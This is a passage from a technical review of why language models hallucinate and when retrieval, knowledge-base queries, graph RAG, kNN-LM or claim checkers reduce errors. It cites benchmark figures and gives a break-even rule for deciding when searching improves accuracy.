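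### Errors by step

In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built WikiSP, an early system of this kind. A separate program linked the entities, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the query. They thought a model couldn't memorise Wikidata's identifiers, so they let it write the names of relations instead. On real search questions, the results exactly matched the expected answers for 65.5% of the test set and 75.6% of the development set. They then examined the 111 failures in the development set.

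The agent in *SPINACH* (2024) instead builds a query piece by piece, running each piece before continuing. In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) ran this agent with the open model gpt-oss-120B on 172 questions and, by coincidence, also had 111 failures to examine.

| Cause of failure | WikiSP | SPINACH |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Wrong relation | 17.1% | 36.9% |
| Wrong query structure | 5.4% | 29.7% |
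| Acceptable answer or query marked wrong | 18.0% | – |
| Not classified | 24.4% | – |

The two columns use different definitions. For SPINACH, the second row covers relations that don't suit the type of entity in the query, and some of these errors began when the agent chose the wrong entity. When asked about WikiLeaks, for example, it picked an entry for a Christian prayer and then looked up the prayer's founder. Entity linking may therefore be involved in more than a third of SPINACH's failures.

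Entity linking tends to favor famous entities, much as Chen and colleagues found that text search favors the best-known person with a name. When several entities matched a name written by the WikiSP model, the system chose the most popular one. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) call this effect entity overshadowing in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*. They tested several linkers on 16,000 short texts, and all were considerably less accurate on the less common of two confusable entities. In *Generative Multimodal Entity Linking* (2023), GPT-3.5 linked 72.0% of common entities correctly but only 37.5% of rare ones.

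When a linker chooses the wrong entity, that entity is often related to the right one. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) examined 100 linking errors in historical texts and found that 41 of the chosen entities were either correct after all or related to the expected one. This is weak evidence that linkers tend to choose related entities when they make mistakes, because the count mixes annotation mistakes with real errors and there is no comparison with randomly chosen entities.

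### Choosing between similar relations

Models often handle the grammar of a query better than its content. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested six recent models on questions about DBpedia, a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia, and found overall accuracy of 16–23%. In the first version of the paper's agent, accuracy was 84% for operators inside the query but 25% for the nodes of the pattern that the database has to match. Later versions raised node accuracy to 59%.

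Many relations in a knowledge base have similar names or meanings, so a model can choose the wrong one. WikiSP looked up the "filming location" of *A Bronx Tale* when asked where the film takes place, but the correct relation was "narrative location". Zhang and Tsuda found in their own tests that their system confused "cause of death" with "manner of death" in a question about Anthony Bourdain. DBpedia has two relations called "origin", under different prefixes, and *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) reports 20 errors from mismatches of this kind. It also reports 11 cases in which the reference query was wrong, so not every mismatch is the model's mistake.

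A model can also draw on its parametric memory when it writes the query. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), a model asked to write a query for an imaginary knowledge graph used the matching Wikidata identifiers, which it had evidently memorised. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) replaced the names and identifiers in Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, with meaningless codes. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy fell by 27.8 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 62.1. Some of this loss may have occurred because the models could no longer use what they had memorised about the database, but the codes also removed the ordinary meaning of the names.

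### How well newer agents do

Newer agents still have trouble with questions that require several linked facts. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) gave two models a frozen copy of Wikidata with 48 million entities and 262 million facts. Half of the 100 questions were about a single entity. The other half were multi-hop questions, which required the model to identify unnamed entities on the way to the answer, such as a race held at a venue that the question only describes. They checked that the database identified exactly one target for each multi-hop question, so missing records are an unlikely cause of failure.

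| Correct answers, out of 50 | Single entity | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, results added to its context | 40 | 9 |
| gpt-6-luna, results kept in a program | 42 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, results added to its context | 40 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, results kept in a program | 46 | 28 |

In the second and fourth rows, the model used code to store and filter its results, and read only selected parts. The database functions were the same, but the limits on how often a model could call them differed. The improvement suggests that agents lose many answers by handling large results badly, which has little to do with confusing one neighbour with another.

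The wording of the questions matters even more. Orzechowski and colleagues tested seven models on UniProt, a database of proteins. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 95.6% of the questions generated from templates, but only 11.8% of 170 questions written by people. Answers had to match the reference result exactly, so some of these failures may be acceptable alternatives, as 18% of WikiSP's failures were. Even so, results on generated questions are a poor guide to what users would see. The winning system in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) had an F1 score of about 0.73 on English questions about DBpedia, where F1 combines precision and completeness.

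### Wrong queries that run without error

Agents' wrong queries usually return something, so checking for empty results catches few of them. When Orzechowski and colleagues deliberately damaged correct queries, 79.2% of those whose answers changed returned nothing, but only 2.5% of the agents' own wrong answers came with an empty result. Tests that use artificial faults can therefore make errors look much easier to catch than they are.

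Another check compares a query with the database's ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things the database contains and the relations that apply to them. UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers, but also 16.8% of the right ones. When the researchers swapped an entity for another of the same type, the main ontologies they compared caught between 0% and 6% of the errors. The two Darwins are an example of such a swap, since both are people and every person has a birthplace.

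A language model that read both the question and the query did better, catching 40.3% of the wrong answers and flagging 16.2% of the right ones. But when the agents revised their answers in response, they corrected 40 wrong answers and changed 83 right answers to wrong ones.

Type checks are more useful while the agent is still searching. Zhang and Tsuda's system, SAGA, hides relations that don't apply to the chosen entity. When it hid "founder" for the Christian prayer, the agent searched again and found the organisation WikiLeaks. SAGA raised the F1 score from SPINACH's 43.5% to 55.7% on one set of questions and from 17.0% to 20.6% on a harder set. But Wikidata's rules about types are sometimes too strict, so on average the filter left only 62.1% of the relations needed for the correct queries visible.

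### Facts that nobody recorded

*Filling in the Blanks?* describes Wikidata's coverage as uneven, partly because volunteers decide what to add. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives a rough measure of the gaps. It uses a language model to generate a knowledge base and checks 1,000 of the entities against Wikidata. Wikidata had no entry for 36.8% of them, and 89% of these missing entities appeared fewer than five times in the generated knowledge base. If the sample is representative, Wikidata lacks about 39% of such rare entities and 25% of the others. However, some of the missing entities may not exist, because a language model named them.

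Coverage therefore tends to be worst for the same obscure subjects that models recall least reliably. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), which studies a system that answers questions about images, attributes errors on little-known entities to sparse coverage. Adding facts from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph to the system's sources raised accuracy on these entities from 44.9% to 52.7%, but only from 70.1% to 71.4% on popular ones. Neither addition would probably help with questions about a potter mentioned only on a museum's website.

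Tests often hide this problem. Xu and colleagues adapted their questions from an older dataset and removed 9% of them, including those about countries' trade partners, which Wikidata didn't record. Wikidata also had no residence for Patrick Henry, so the reference query for "Where did Patrick Henry live?" used his place of birth. WikiSP looked for his residence, found nothing and was marked wrong. On this question, the benchmark rewarded substituting a neighbouring relation.

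Missing records can also produce false statements. The reference query for "Is Frank Herbert still alive?" checks that Wikidata contains no date of death for him. This works for a famous author because someone has recorded his death. The same query could return "yes" for an obscure potter who died long ago if nobody recorded the death.

### What systems do when the answer is missing

When a query returns no result, WikiSP asks GPT-3 and labels the answer as a guess. GPT-3 alone answered 7.1% of the development questions wrongly. Xu and colleagues report that the combined system gave wrong answers to 3.7% and incomplete answers to another 5.5%. But the 3.7% counts only GPT-3's wrong guesses on questions that WikiSP failed. Some of those failures were wrong answers from Wikidata, which don't trigger the fallback, so the figure assumes that users notice and reject those answers. Xu and colleagues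 display the query's interpretation to help users spot such errors. A user who sees "filming location" may notice the mistake, but "Charles Darwin, place of birth" doesn't show that the system chose the wrong man.

The SPINACH agent's prompt includes a guarantee that Wikidata contains the answer and an instruction to continue until the agent finds it. This is reasonable on a test where every question is answerable. In ordinary use, where Wikidata may lack the answer, it pushes the agent towards the nearest record that fits, much as tests that give no credit for abstaining push a model to guess.

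Instead of writing a query, other systems fetch the part of the knowledge graph around the entities in the question and have a model pick the answer from it. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) measured how Llama 4 Scout responds when that part lacks the answer. The model had to choose entities from the retrieved graph or reply "unknown".

| | WebQSP | CWQ (more complex questions) | PUGG (Polish) |
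|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer was in the retrieved graph | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |
| Model abstained when it was absent | 39.1% | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Model abstained when it was present | 3.6% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Answers that were wrong when it was present | 38.7% | 42.4% | 42.5% |

When the answer was absent and the model didn't abstain, it could only name another entity from the same part of the graph. The test's design made these errors neighbours of the right answer, so they aren't evidence of how the model stores facts. The last row shows that finding the right record isn't enough if a model still has to choose between it and the records around it.

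### Outdated records and missing relations

A knowledge base can correctly store facts that are no longer current. *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019) explains that Elizabeth Taylor has two "spouse" records for Richard Burton, with different start and end dates, because they married twice. Editors can mark invalid records as deprecated, but that label isn't meant for facts that are just old. A query that ignores dates can therefore return a museum's former director along with the current one. If nobody has recorded the change, even a query that checks the dates will return the former director. Once an editor corrects the record, every later query can use the correction, whereas updating a model's parameters would require more training.

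Some questions have no matching relation in the knowledge base. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) found that a deployed system couldn't answer "how many cells in human body" because it didn't support the relation. When a question is vague, a model may choose a different relation from the expected one. For "What did Martin Luther King Jr do in his life?", the expected relation in the WikiSP benchmark was "movement", but the model chose "occupation". A question such as why the potter gave up making jugs would be harder, because the answer is an explanation that may not fit into a triple.

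### Graphs built from text

A language model can extend a knowledge base's coverage by extracting triples from documents. Systems that search the resulting graph can follow links between facts in different documents. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) points out that ordinary text retrieval may overlook these links. But the extraction loses information. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini build graphs from the documents behind several question sets, and only about 65.5% of the answer entities for Natural Questions made it into the graph.

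They then compared retrieval methods, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write the answers. HippoRAG2 uses a graph to find passages but gives the model the original text.

| F1 score | Natural Questions (one fact) | HotpotQA (several facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3% | 25.0% |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3% | 42.6% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0% | 63.0% |

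The graph was most useful as a guide to the text and worked badly as a replacement for it. Some graph methods also encouraged unsupported answers. When the documents couldn't answer a question, the correct response was that the information was insufficient. Text retrieval led to that response 96% of the time, triples alone 98.7%, and broad summaries of related parts of the graph 19.3%. A summary of a whole topic nearly always contains something relevant, even when the specific fact is missing.

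### Memory, text and records compared

| | Parametric memory | Text retrieval | Knowledge-base lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where blending can enter | During recall, when stored facts overlap | In embedding search, and when the model combines passages | In linking, in choosing the relation and in wording the answer, but not in the exact lookup |
| What a missing fact looks like | A fluent guess, unless the model abstains | The closest available passages, which may concern something else | An empty result if the query is right, or a true record about something else if it is wrong |
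| How to detect an error | Ask repeatedly, which misses consistent errors, or check an outside source | Check that the passage is about the right subject, contains the answer and is current | Compare the entity, relation and dates in the query with the question, since a valid source and a successful query aren't enough |

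## When combining memory with outside sources reduces errors

A hybrid system answers partly from parametric memory and partly from an outside source, such as documents or a knowledge base. If a model blends nearby examples to fill a gap in its memory, supplying the missing fact should remove the error. This mostly holds. In the test on pairs of similar scientists, putting both profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors. Retrieved text is harder to use than a short profile, and the models that Joren and colleagues compared still made some errors when the text contained enough information to answer.

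However, the rival explanations predict the same result, so this is only weak evidence for interpolation. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, for example, predicts that retrieval will help because the size of the model's memory doesn't limit how many facts can be stored outside the model.

Outside a test, the system has to find the right fact itself, and its search can return text that makes the answer worse.

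### A break-even rule

Four quantities determine whether searching raises accuracy on a given type of question:

- **a** is the model's closed-book accuracy.
- **r** is the chance that the search finds sufficient evidence.
- **c** is the accuracy when it does.
- **w** is the accuracy when it doesn't.

Accuracy with search is the average of c and w, weighted by how often each case occurs. Searching therefore helps when

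r c + (1 − r) w > a

Two invented cases show how the result can go either way:

| | a | r | c | w | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Famous fact | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.855 + 0.06 = 0.915 |

Search more than triples accuracy on the rare fact, but lowers it by 3.5 points on the famous one. As long as c is greater than w, one can also solve for the lowest r at which searching breaks even:

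r = (a − w) / (c − w)

For the rare fact, this is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, so searching reduces errors if it finds the answer more than one time in eight. For the famous fact, it is 0.35/0.35, or 1. Even a perfect search would only match the model's memory, because the model is no more accurate when it reads the answer than when it recalls it. The result for the famous fact is sensitive to c. If c were 0.99 instead of 0.95, accuracy with search would be 0.951, and the loss would become a tiny gain.

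The rule compares accuracy, but because a model can also decline to answer, its accuracy and its number of errors can both rise. Suppose without search the model gets 20 of 100 rare facts right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 70. With search it gets 66 right and, if it never declines, 34 wrong. That is 46 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones, so searching is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.9 times the benefit of a right one (46/24).

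### Searching only for obscure subjects

In Mallen and colleagues' 2022 study, GPT-3 answered about 34% of PopQA questions correctly from memory and 41% when it received the top passage from a Wikipedia search. The search corrected wrong answers to 17% of the questions but made correct answers wrong on 10%, for a net gain of 7 points.

The top passage contained the answer for about 42% of the questions. From the published breakdown, one can calculate how the model did on each group:

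| | Share of questions | Right from memory | Right with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contained the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Passage did not contain it | 58% | 22% | 10% |

In terms of the rule, r is 0.42, c is 0.84 and w is 0.10. Useful passages added about 14 points to overall accuracy, but the model also relied on passages that didn't help, which took away about 7 points, half of the gain.

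Their remedy, adaptive retrieval, aims to search only when memory is unreliable. For each relation, such as a film's director, they used part of the data to choose a threshold for monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The system searched when the page had fewer views than that and otherwise relied on the model. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote itself a background passage when it didn't search. This version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, about 5 percentage points more than the best method that handled every question the same way.

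The thresholds are out of date, since newer models recall far more. Using popularity to decide when to search still makes sense, because even Gemini 3 Pro recalled facts from little-visited pages less reliably than facts from popular ones. But a subject's popularity is an imperfect guide to whether a model will recall a particular fact about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and then named a paper he hadn't written. A system that searched only for obscure people would have relied on memory in that case.

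### Mixing in stored neighbours

Another hybrid interpolates by design. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced kNN-LM, which combines a language model's next-word probabilities with those of the nearest examples in a store. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model over a collection of text. At each position, save the model's internal vector together with the word that came next.
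2. When predicting a new word, compute the vector for the current context and find the k saved vectors closest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight of e^(−distance), and add up the weights for each next word to get a probability p_kNN.
4. Mix the two sets of probabilities: p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM.

For example, suppose the model has to complete "Cal comes from", and the right answer is Quito. On its own, the model gives Lima 40% and Quito 5%. The store contains a sentence about Ana, who comes from Lima, at distance 1, and one about Ben, who comes from Oslo, at distance 2. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the neighbours give Lima 73%. If the store also has a sentence about Cal at distance 0, its weight is 1 and the neighbours give Quito 67%. With λ = 0.25, the results are:

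| | Lima | Quito |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 5% |
| Mixed, no sentence about Cal in the store | 48% | 4% |
| Mixed, with a sentence about Cal | 36% | 20% |

When Cal's record is missing from the store, the mixture makes the neighbour's answer more likely. When the store has the record, the mixture makes the right answer four times as likely, but Lima still ranks first unless λ is above about 0.45. A larger λ would give the store more influence, but would also do more harm when the record is missing.

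Khandelwal and colleagues found that adding a store built from a model's own training text lowered its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 18.65 to 16.12, without further training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In another test, a model trained on 100 million words and given a store of 3 billion words reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion without a store reached 15.17. They found the method most useful for rare patterns, including facts.

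Later work found that these gains don't extend to every task. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) showed that mixing made predictions slightly worse for most words but much better for a minority, which improved the average. In longer generated passages, the small losses cancelled the gains. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that kNN-LM helped on tasks that depend mainly on memory but not on reasoning tasks that combine several facts, where it often failed even when the search returned the right neighbours.

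kNN-LM also shows why most current hybrids put documents in the prompt. It only adjusts the probability of the next word, so the model never reads the sentence about Cal or checks whether it is about the right person. A model with that sentence in its prompt can at least check, though it may still get it wrong.

### Letting the model decide when to search

A system can use the model's output, rather than page views, to determine when to search. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this by inserting special markers into its training examples, including one that triggers a search. When the model gives that marker a high enough probability, the system fetches several passages and the model writes a continuation from each. The model then uses other markers to grade whether each passage is relevant and supports what it wrote, and the system keeps the best continuation.

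On PopQA questions about little-known subjects, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 54.9%. The same base model scored 48.7% when it was trained on the same examples without the markers and given retrieved passages. The two models differ in the grading of passages as well as the decision to search, so the comparison doesn't show how much the decision contributed.

A model can make this decision well only if it can tell which facts it lacks. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability with 350 short questions. Some asked about invented artworks and research papers, while others used the same templates to ask about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues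 suggest that obscure items leave enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess.

If familiarity also determines when a model searches, the model might look up a paper that doesn't exist but rely on memory for a real paper it has little information about. This is a guess, because the experiment measured when models answered, not when they searched. Thinking may help some models judge whether they have enough information to answer. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models declined less often with thinking.

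### The same model with and without search

The main part of *HalluHard* compares models with and without web search on longer, harder tasks. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. For the first three subjects, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims in each, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, they measured the share of answers that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

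| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped in six of the eight comparisons and cut the average rate by half for Claude and by 29% for GPT. The rate rose by two or three points in the other two, GPT on law and Claude on programming, but differences that small could arise by chance in samples of this size. GPT's rate on law without search also ranged from 25.7% to 33.5% depending on how much reasoning it did. The two increases are therefore better evidence that search sometimes doesn't help than that it does harm.

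The drop in hallucinations looks larger than the change in false statements because the definition counts a true claim as hallucinated if the model cites the wrong source for it. Models without search must cite sources from memory, and a title and author can be harder to recall than the finding. The 84% rate on research papers therefore doesn't mean that 84% of Claude's statements were false.

For research papers, the two kinds of failure responded differently to search:

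| | Source missing or wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| With search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| With search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the citation errors for both Claude and GPT. Unsupported claims fell by about two thirds for Claude and less than a third for GPT. In one typical failure, a model found and correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrongly claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

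Fan and colleagues found that many research papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains part of the gap in their hallucination rates. A system can therefore hallucinate less by citing sources that are easier to read, even if specialists would prefer the original paper.

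On short questions with one clear answer, search does much better. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. In Kalai and colleagues' test without search, GPT-5 got 49% right, though the settings may have differed. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

Search also had little room to reduce errors on LongFact, which checks individual claims in longer answers about well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models can reach an error rate of around 1% without browsing, so search could remove at most one error per hundred claims. OpenAI reports error rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five of its models with browsing, on LongFact's two sets of questions and a similar test of biographies.

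Published hallucination rates for newer models need care in such comparisons. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's published rate from 4.2% to 2% on the afternoon of its launch, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI called the changes fixes that made the numbers its best estimate of the available models' performance. Corrections of two or three percentage points can be as large as the effect of search on an easy test, so a fair comparison needs the same model, questions and scoring with and without search.

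### Declining when the evidence is missing

In the break-even rule, w is low when a model answers from text that doesn't contain the answer. If the model declined to answer in these cases, it would lose a few lucky guesses but avoid most of the errors. To do this, it needs to recognise that the answer is missing, even when the text contains something similar.

*Calling the AI bluff* (2026) describes a simple test of this by Earn an Honest Dollar, a marketplace where software agents sell services to one another. The marketplace made 42 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair differed by one row. Only one page in each pair contained the requested detail, but both contained a decoy, such as an old price when the question asked for the current one, or a fact-checker's name when it asked for the author's.

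Without special instructions, 16 models together invented an answer in 70.7% of cases where the detail was missing. When they were told to leave such fields empty and not to guess, the rate fell to 20.2%. The models differed widely with this instruction. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented one field out of 36, and Solar Pro 4 invented 19.

The decoys resemble neighbours in memory, since each is a true detail of the right type that answers a different question. But the model can see everything on the page, so a missing memory can't be the only cause. The large effect of one instruction suggests that many models could tell the decoy from the answer but gave a response because the task seemed to require one. Each model ran the test only once, so small differences in rank mean little. A full evaluation also has to count how often the instruction makes a model leave out a detail that is on the page.

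### Checking claims after writing

A system can also let the model write first and look for evidence afterwards. A common method, SAFE, breaks an answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes up to five search queries, each based on what earlier searches returned, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE reads only the short excerpts on a search results page, so it can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is further down in the document, or accept a false one because an excerpt is ambiguous. For *HalluHard*, they built a checker that opens the sources. At each step, it collects five candidate sources and reads up to two web pages and one PDF. It stops when a model judges the evidence sufficient, or after five steps. An embedding search then selects about 1,500 words for the final judgement,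 so the checker can also pick a passage about the wrong neighbour.

They compared the checkers with two people who judged more than 120 claims about research papers:

| Agreement with the human labels | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| *HalluHard* checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

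The human checkers took about ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim. The *HalluHard* checker cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search and took about as long. Judging whether the source supports the claim was again the difficult part, and the models' own answers also failed most often on source support.

An imperfect checker can remove many errors. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false and a checker judges 88% of both true and false claims correctly, deleting every claim it rejects leaves 36 false claims and 616 true ones. The share of false claims falls from 30% to 5.5%, but 84 true claims are also deleted. This assumes that the checker is equally reliable on both kinds, which the agreement figures don't establish. Fan and colleagues used their checker to score answers and didn't test whether it improves them.

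Rewriting rejected claims is riskier than deleting them. In tests by Orzechowski and colleagues, database agents that revised their work after criticism spoiled more answers than they corrected.

A checker that reads documents adds information the model hasn't stored, which a threshold on the model's own confidence doesn't do. The checker can therefore accept fewer false statements without rejecting more true ones.

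### Whether closed-book errors still matter

People who follow hallucination benchmarks disagree about how useful closed-book scores are. Some argue that tests such as AA-Omniscience measure models without search, while many people use products that have it, and that such tests give no credit for hedged answers. They also argue that users should check anything important whether a model is wrong 3% of the time or 30%.

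The SimpleQA results support this argument for short questions. If a product looks up nearly every such question and gets 95% right, users can learn little from its closed-book score about the errors they will see.

Agents can't look up every statement, because a program or long report relies on hundreds of small facts, such as the name of a function or the year of a law, and searching for each would be slow and expensive. If an agent leaves 250 of them unchecked and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. The agent's accuracy from memory then determines how many errors reach the finished work.

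The model also uses its memory to decide whether to look something up, to write the query and to recognise a result about the wrong person. Once an error enters a conversation, it can become evidence for later answers. In *HalluHard*, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones.

The programming results support this view. Even with search available, 29% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers contained an invented package, function or something similar. The study doesn't report how many of these the model tried to look up, so the errors may come from unchecked memory or from failed searches.

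Both arguments can be right, each about a different use. Fan and colleagues expect that better reading tools and more computation will reduce unsupported claims about cited sources. They consider obscure facts a harder problem because new ones keep appearing. They conclude that models need both search and better ways to detect when they lack a fact.

### When hybrids help

With the break-even rule, a developer can base the choice on measurements. These should be separate for each type of question, because an average over famous and rare facts can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

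| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Memory is weak | Closed-book accuracy (a), by how common the fact is |
| The search usually finds the answer | Share of questions with sufficient evidence (r) |
| The model reads the evidence correctly | Accuracy with sufficient evidence (c), and how often cited sources support the claims |
| Poor evidence does little harm | Accuracy with insufficient evidence (w), compared with closed-book accuracy on the same questions |
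| The model searches when it needs to | Closed-book accuracy on the questions it chose not to look up |
| Errors fall as well as accuracy rising | Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately |

The value of r also depends on the language and wording of the question. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test in which researchers asked six search-enabled models daily questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. According to the paper, a wrong name in the question makes a correct answer harder to find, and a model can fail to extract a fact from a document in a language it learned poorly. A developer who measures r only on clear English questions would probably overestimate it.

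A system would need different designs to answer questions about Kalai's dissertation title and Kalai's birthday. The title is probably online in several places, so a search has a good chance of helping. The birthday may not be online at all. A search for it could return many pages about Kalai's career and none with the birthday, and the model could then answer wrongly by taking another date from one of those pages instead of declining to answer.
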